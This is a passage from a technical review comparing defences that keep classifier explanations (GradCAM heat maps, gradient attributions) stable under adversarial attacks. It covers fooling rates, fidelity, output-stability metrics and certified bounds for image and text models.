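The fooling rate is the share of heat maps that the attack brings close enough to the square. Seven people judged sample maps to help set the threshold for "close enough". The table gives results for the targeted prediction-preserving attack, which is also the attack its explanation-aware methods were trained on. The last column is the average distance between the heat maps of the defended and original models on unaltered images.

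| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Distance from original maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.044 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.036 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.047 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.099 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.045 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.095 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.093 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.050 |
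| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.108 |

The three ordinary methods reduced the fooling rate to 0% after rounding. They also resisted the untargeted attack. The Pearson correlation between heat maps before and after that attack averaged 0.86 to 0.89, compared with −0.47 for the undefended models. However, the methods lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points.

The attack used in training mattered more than the attribution term. X-PGD-AT failed completely when trained on the prediction-preserving attack, but its fooling rate was 0.2% when trained on prediction-only attacks and 1.3% when trained on dual attacks. A likely reason is that the prediction-preserving attack pushes the image towards its correct label, so the classification loss has little to correct and training must rely almost entirely on the attribution term.

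X-TRADES is an exception. It protected explanations as well as ordinary TRADES did, with clean accuracy 8.3 points higher. It is the better choice for someone who worries only about attacks that keep the label. However, it did not protect predictions. Under dual attacks, its robust accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 31.5% for TRADES.

Some of the failures may be due to too little training. The explanation-aware extensions used batches of 1,000 images, while the ordinary methods used batches of 128. With 40,000 training images, the extensions got 40 weight updates per epoch instead of 313. Hahnemann and colleagues also report that their search for good settings mostly failed for prediction-preserving attacks. The experiment shows that the ordinary methods can be enough for GradCAM, but it is weaker evidence that attribution terms cannot help.

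An epoch took 91 to 96 seconds with ordinary adversarial training and 589 to 612 seconds with the explanation-aware methods, about six times as long. The explanation-aware attacks used 200 steps instead of seven, and each step had to compute the heat map and differentiate through it. With EGAT, Chen and colleagues avoid most of this extra work by attacking only the classification loss.

The defences also worked against target maps that were not used in training. Hahnemann and colleagues trained models on dual attacks that highlighted one half of the image, then attacked them with the other half as the target. The fooling rate was at most 1.0% for all four methods they tried. But the attacks may have been weaker in this experiment, because robust accuracy was 49% to 57%, compared with 26% to 30% for the same methods when the target was the square.

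The ordinary methods protected predictions much less well than explanations. Under dual attacks with the square, robust accuracy was 31% to 38%. PGD-AT's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 35.1%, yet the heat maps before and after the attack had an average correlation of 0.86. For many images, the label went from right to wrong while the heat map hardly changed. Manna and Sett argue that a faithful explanation should change when the prediction does. If they are right, this stability is partly undesirable, because a user could see the wrong label next to a sensible heat map highlighting the object.

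### A heat map that never changes

If a model gives every image the same heat map, no attack can change its explanations, but they are useless. RAR's attribution term compares the model only with itself, so it is zero for such a model. The model would also get a perfect score on a test that only compares heat maps before and after an attack.

Hahnemann and colleagues detect this problem with a measure they call fidelity, which is the last column of the table above:

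$$\mathrm{Fid} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[d\big(h'(x),h(x)\big)\big].$$

Lower fidelity scores are better, despite the name. Suppose the heat maps have two cells, and the original model gives (1, 0) for one image and (0, 1) for another. If the defended model always gives (0.5, 0.5), an attack doesn't change its heat maps, but fidelity is 0.25 for both images because the maps don't match the original model's.

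For comparison, Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, measured an average distance of 0.067 between the GradCAM maps of an image and a random other image, using undefended ResNet20 models on CIFAR-10. If both experiments scaled the maps in the same way, the ordinary methods, at 0.036 to 0.047, preserved a fair amount of the original explanations, while X-PGD-AT (0.099) and CRC (0.108) did worse than substituting another image's map. X-PGD-AT's loss function may be partly responsible for its score, because it compares the original map only with the altered image's map and does not directly constrain the clean image's map.

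Fidelity measures agreement with the old model rather than faithfulness to the new one. Adversarial training may teach the network to use different features, and a faithful heat map should then change. Comparing the new model's heat maps for different images would test more directly for constant explanations, without treating the old model as the standard.

The same problem complicates Chen, Huang and colleagues' argument in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024). They trained image classifiers with PGD-AT plus a term that either rewarded or punished stable explanations under random noise. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network had a robust accuracy of about 35% in both cases. They then tried to make one image's explanation match another's and counted a larger remaining distance as greater robustness. That distance was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷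 with the reward and 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ with the punishment, so training for stability appeared to make explanations less robust.

But the distances before the attack were already 3.6 and 19.0, and the attack closed similar shares of them, 64% in one model and 60% in the other. Rewarding stability had apparently made the explanations of different images more alike, so every target was close from the start. By this measure, a model that gave every image the same explanation would be the least robust, even though no attack could change its explanations.

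These results also suggest caution about applying the Karlsruhe finding to other attribution methods. Chen, Huang and colleagues used input times gradient. Adversarial training (PGD-AT) hurt the small network, where the attack closed 59% of the gap, compared with 40% under ordinary training. It helped a ResNet18, where the share fell from 56% to 32%.

### Sparser gradients, steadier under noise

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made simple gradient and Integrated Gradients explanations more stable under random noise and concentrated their scores on fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index of the simple gradient rose from 0.49 to 0.68, where 0 means all pixels have equal scores and values near 1 mean one pixel has nearly all of the total score.

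They also report a harmful side effect, which they measure by relative output stability:

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\big\lVert(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution, $z$ contains the model's raw class scores, and $x'$ is a nearby image with the same predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the simple gradient's score on this metric, where lower is better, rose from 2.33 to 2.55. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can change noticeably even when the output barely changes.

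The ratio can get worse even if explanations become steadier. For example, if the attribution changes by 0.10 while the output changes by 1.0, the ratio is 0.10. If adversarial training halves the attribution change to 0.05 but cuts the output change to 0.2, the ratio rises to 0.25. The formula also divides each pixel's change by its original score, so maps with many scores near zero can produce very large values. Adversarial training makes outputs steadier and maps sparser, and both effects could raise the ratio.

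To improve the score, Bhusal and colleagues added a block that blurs the network's early feature maps. This lowered the ratio from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but it only fell from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. They then asked 65 graduate students to rate their trust in the model's classification from 1 to 5, based on its heat map. The average was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring added. These ratings measure plausibility, since the students could not see what the models had used to classify the images.

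Adversarial training again lowered clean accuracy substantially, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on the Imagenette photographs. With blurring, Imagenette accuracy fell to 66.6%. Robust accuracy on Imagenette still reached only 12% to 14%.

### Bounds that do not depend on an attack

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certified bound would instead limit how far any allowed change could move the explanation. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, start from a linear approximation of the attribution:

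$$A(x+\delta)\approx A(x)+J\delta, \qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\lVert J\delta\rVert_2=\varepsilon\,\sigma_{\max}(J).$$

$J$ contains the attribution's derivatives with respect to the input, and its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}(J)$, is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. A tighter version of the bound also requires the label to stay the same. The bounds held for all 10 million attacked samples that Wang and Kong tested.

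However, the linear approximation can miss sudden changes. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at (1.00, 0.99), the gradient is constant nearby, so $J$ is zero and the formula predicts no change. Yet moving to (0.99, 1.00) changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A strict guarantee must also account for the error in the linear approximation.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the model's results. If the vote is clear enough, no small change to the input can overturn it. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this to attributions by treating them as a segmentation, with each pixel assigned a class such as "important" or "unimportant". In the simplest case, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and a pixel is "important" in at least 97.7% of noisy copies, the vote for that pixel holds for any change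 to the input of length up to 0.5. The guarantee covers the smoothed explanation, not the original one, and requires many runs of the model. Because the method relies on sampling, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, tested a weaker guarantee on both images and text. They keep the features that an attribution selects, add back random others, and estimate how often the prediction stays the same. For any attribution method, about 150 samples are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. They argue that earlier certificates needed heavy smoothing, which reduced accuracy, and that mild smoothing gives a better trade-off. Their guarantee concerns whether the selected words still support the prediction, which is closer to sufficiency than to attribution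 stability. It does not limit how much the highlights would move if someone reworded the text.

Noppel adds that a guarantee around one input does not necessarily extend to every input, however much computing power is available. With the max function, for example, the gradient at (3, 0) cannot flip unless the input moves by at least 2.1, but at (1.00, 0.99) a move of just over 0.007 is enough. No single positive distance is safe for every input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the line where the two coordinates are equal and the gradient flips.

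### From pixels to words

The Karlsruhe experiments limited attacks to 8/255 per colour value in both training and testing, so the models were trained on the kind of change they were later tested on. Embedding noise for text usually doesn't match the later attacks in this way. The noise in the medical coding experiment was far too weak to imitate a change of wording, so the nearly unchanged predictions there do not show that text classifiers avoid losing accuracy as image classifiers did.

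More noise would not necessarily solve the problem, because a region around "dull" large enough to include "tedious" may also include words with other meanings. A model that learned to ignore all these differences would probably lose accuracy. Training on real substitutions avoids this if the substitutes preserve meaning, but many of TextFooler's do not.

The results for text also differ. In the DARE experiments on medical texts, FAR's attribution loss made explanations more stable than ordinary adversarial training did. The attribution method may explain part of the difference. GradCAM averages over 64 coarse cells, and its heat maps depend on late features that adversarial training keeps stable. Integrated Gradients follows the gradient back to each token and must score words such as "not" and "good" separately. FAR had also trained on the attack used in the test, so a fair comparison would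 give both methods the same substitutions and number of weight updates. It would also report how far their explanations of unaltered texts had moved from the original model's.

Text has one advantage for certification, which is that the number of possible edits is finite. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable substitutes, there are 100 ways to replace one word and 4,750 ways to replace two. A researcher could compute the explanation for every version and find the exact worst case for that list of substitutes. Replacing two words in a 2,000-word hospital record gives about 50 million versions, so this kind of certificate is practical only for short texts.
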